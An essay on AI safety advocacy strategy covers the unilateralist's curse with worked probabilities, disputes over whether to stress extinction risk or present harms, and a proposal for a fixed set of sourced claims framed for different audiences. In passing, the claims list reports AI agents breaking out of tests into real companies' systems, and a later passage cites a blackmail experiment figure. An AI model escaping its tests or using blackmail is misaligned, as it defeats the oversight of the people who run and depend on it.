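When many people can each publish a message, it comes out as soon as one of them thinks publishing it is a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can cause harm even if everyone wants only the common good.

Suppose a dramatic claim would damage the cause of AI safety, and its true value is −1. Several campaigners estimate that value independently, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single campaigner makes this mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* campaigners does is

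1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

which is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Nobody in the example is reckless. The group publishes because the most optimistic estimate decides, and the most optimistic of twenty estimates is usually too high.

If five campaigners held a majority vote instead, they would publish the harmful claim only 3% of the time and an equally beneficial claim, with a value of +1, 97% of the time. People who can't consult one another can hold their own ideas to a higher standard. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when good and bad ideas are equally common, and true values vary as much as errors do, two people should each act on an idea only if they estimate its value above 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is a problem for people who ignore their own fallibility and not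 for everyone who acts alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the electorate could include outsiders affected by the decision, and that people may remember mainly the unilateral acts that turned out well.

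Coxon's resignation poses the same difficulty. Anthropic's staff might have voted against his thread and the public for it. The outcome would then depend more on who voted than on anyone's errors.

Real campaigners also differ from the model in that their errors are not independent, because they read the same websites and talk to one another. That lowers the chance that somebody publishes a bad claim, but a vote can't correct a mistake they all share. Most published messages reach few people, which limits the harm from a typical bad one. But if appealing warnings tend to be less accurate, inaccurate messages are more likely to be among the few that spread. Sherman's case also shows that critics can give an obscure remark a large audience.

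### What do people lack?

AI safety advocates also disagree about which message to repeat, partly because they disagree about what is missing.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised a lobbying plan for ControlAI, thinks the difficulty is awareness. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, while policy organisations worry about respectability as though the difficulty were persuasion. On this view, advocates should raise extinction first and discuss it plainly. By September, most Americans polled by Quinnipiac said they were concerned about extinction, so his argument now fits the public less well, though it may still fit legislators.

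*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* focuses on the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and argues that most people who shape AI policy don't believe the problem exists. Persuading them takes private meetings and careful evidence more than viral videos. The commentator Anton Leicht also opposes a popular movement, but for a different reason. He told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he fears a badly run movement would ruin both.

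Advocates have spent about a decade trying to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into this effort, which helped place people in AI labs, universities and government. Transformer argues that this secluded approach bred distrust and left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populists. In a survey that asked 17 experts in the field about the field's biggest mistakes, the most common complaints were insularity and overly theoretical arguments. Nobody knows how policy would have developed if the same money had gone into public campaigning.

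Others would start with the harm AI does now. The Brookings Institution has criticised mainstream AI safety for favouring abstract future scenarios over damage to marginalised communities. People who hold this view care about job losses, deepfakes and discrimination for their own sake, not as a way to interest the public in extinction risk.

Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, attributes job losses, surveillance and data centers to one cause, a small group of billionaires whom nobody holds to account. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, argues for using the things people already worry about as "side roads" to that subject. Leicht objects that a coalition that wins a moratorium on data centers or a child safety law could disband with nothing done about superintelligence.

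The polls support part of the coalition's case. Far more Americans want AI regulation than worry about extinction, so a movement that required members to worry about extinction would turn away many potential allies. But no published study seems to show that people who join because they oppose a data center later support limits on superintelligence. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see a message about jobs, a message about extinction or neither, and then asking them all whether they support a law limiting superintelligence.

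People who warn about extinction and people who warn about immediate harms compete more for money and legislative time than for public attention. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines make people care less about immediate harms.

### Many framings of the same checked claims

A campaign can combine the two approaches by fixing what it claims and varying how, and by whom, it presents those claims. The fixed set might include these:

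- AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and some of their own researchers say there is no plan yet for controlling them.
- In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems.
- AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 16% on average.
- Governments should require AI companies to meet independent safety standards.

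Each claim would come with a source, a date and its main caveat. A creator who talks about work could use the second claim to discuss handing an office's files to an AI agent, and a science channel could explain the disagreement behind the 16% figure. Quinnipiac's poll found broad support for independent standards, which suggests that audiences who disagree about extinction could support the same demand.

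Making the same claim in different words, through different messengers, keeps most of the benefit of variety. In the illustration above, 20 copies of one text from different messengers were worth 13 independent attempts, and rewriting the text for each audience should raise that number. This approach would also keep some of the benefits of repetition, because people would hear the same facts and the same demand. But they would be slower to recognise a claim whose wording keeps changing than a slogan like the book's title.

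People who favour variety might object that a fixed set of messages makes the movement sound scripted. The video essayist CJ the X, who advised MIRI and mentored creators at the Berkeley camp, told its organisers that they needed to give up control of the narrative, and doubted that they could "let go of being right". A creator whose audience trusts her judgement could lose that trust by reading out a campaign's lines. The set should therefore limit only factual claims and leave her free to choose her subject, tone and even her conclusion. Campaigners would also have to revise the set as evidence changes, or they would repeat outdated figures such as the 96% from the blackmail experiment.

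One objection is that broad agreement produces bland claims. Unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have all backed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Karnofsky warns that versions of the message this easy to accept leave out important details, such as why a system that passes its tests might still be dangerous.

The way groups choose claims can make this worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member can block a decision. If 20 groups must all approve a beneficial claim with a value of +1, and their errors are like those in the earlier example, there is a 97% chance that at least one will veto it. A majority vote avoids both problems, as long as the groups don't all share the same blind spot.

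An agreed set of messages binds only the groups that adopt it. The next researcher to resign from an AI company will write her own post, and the set will help only if the journalists and creators who spread her warning check that warning against the evidence.
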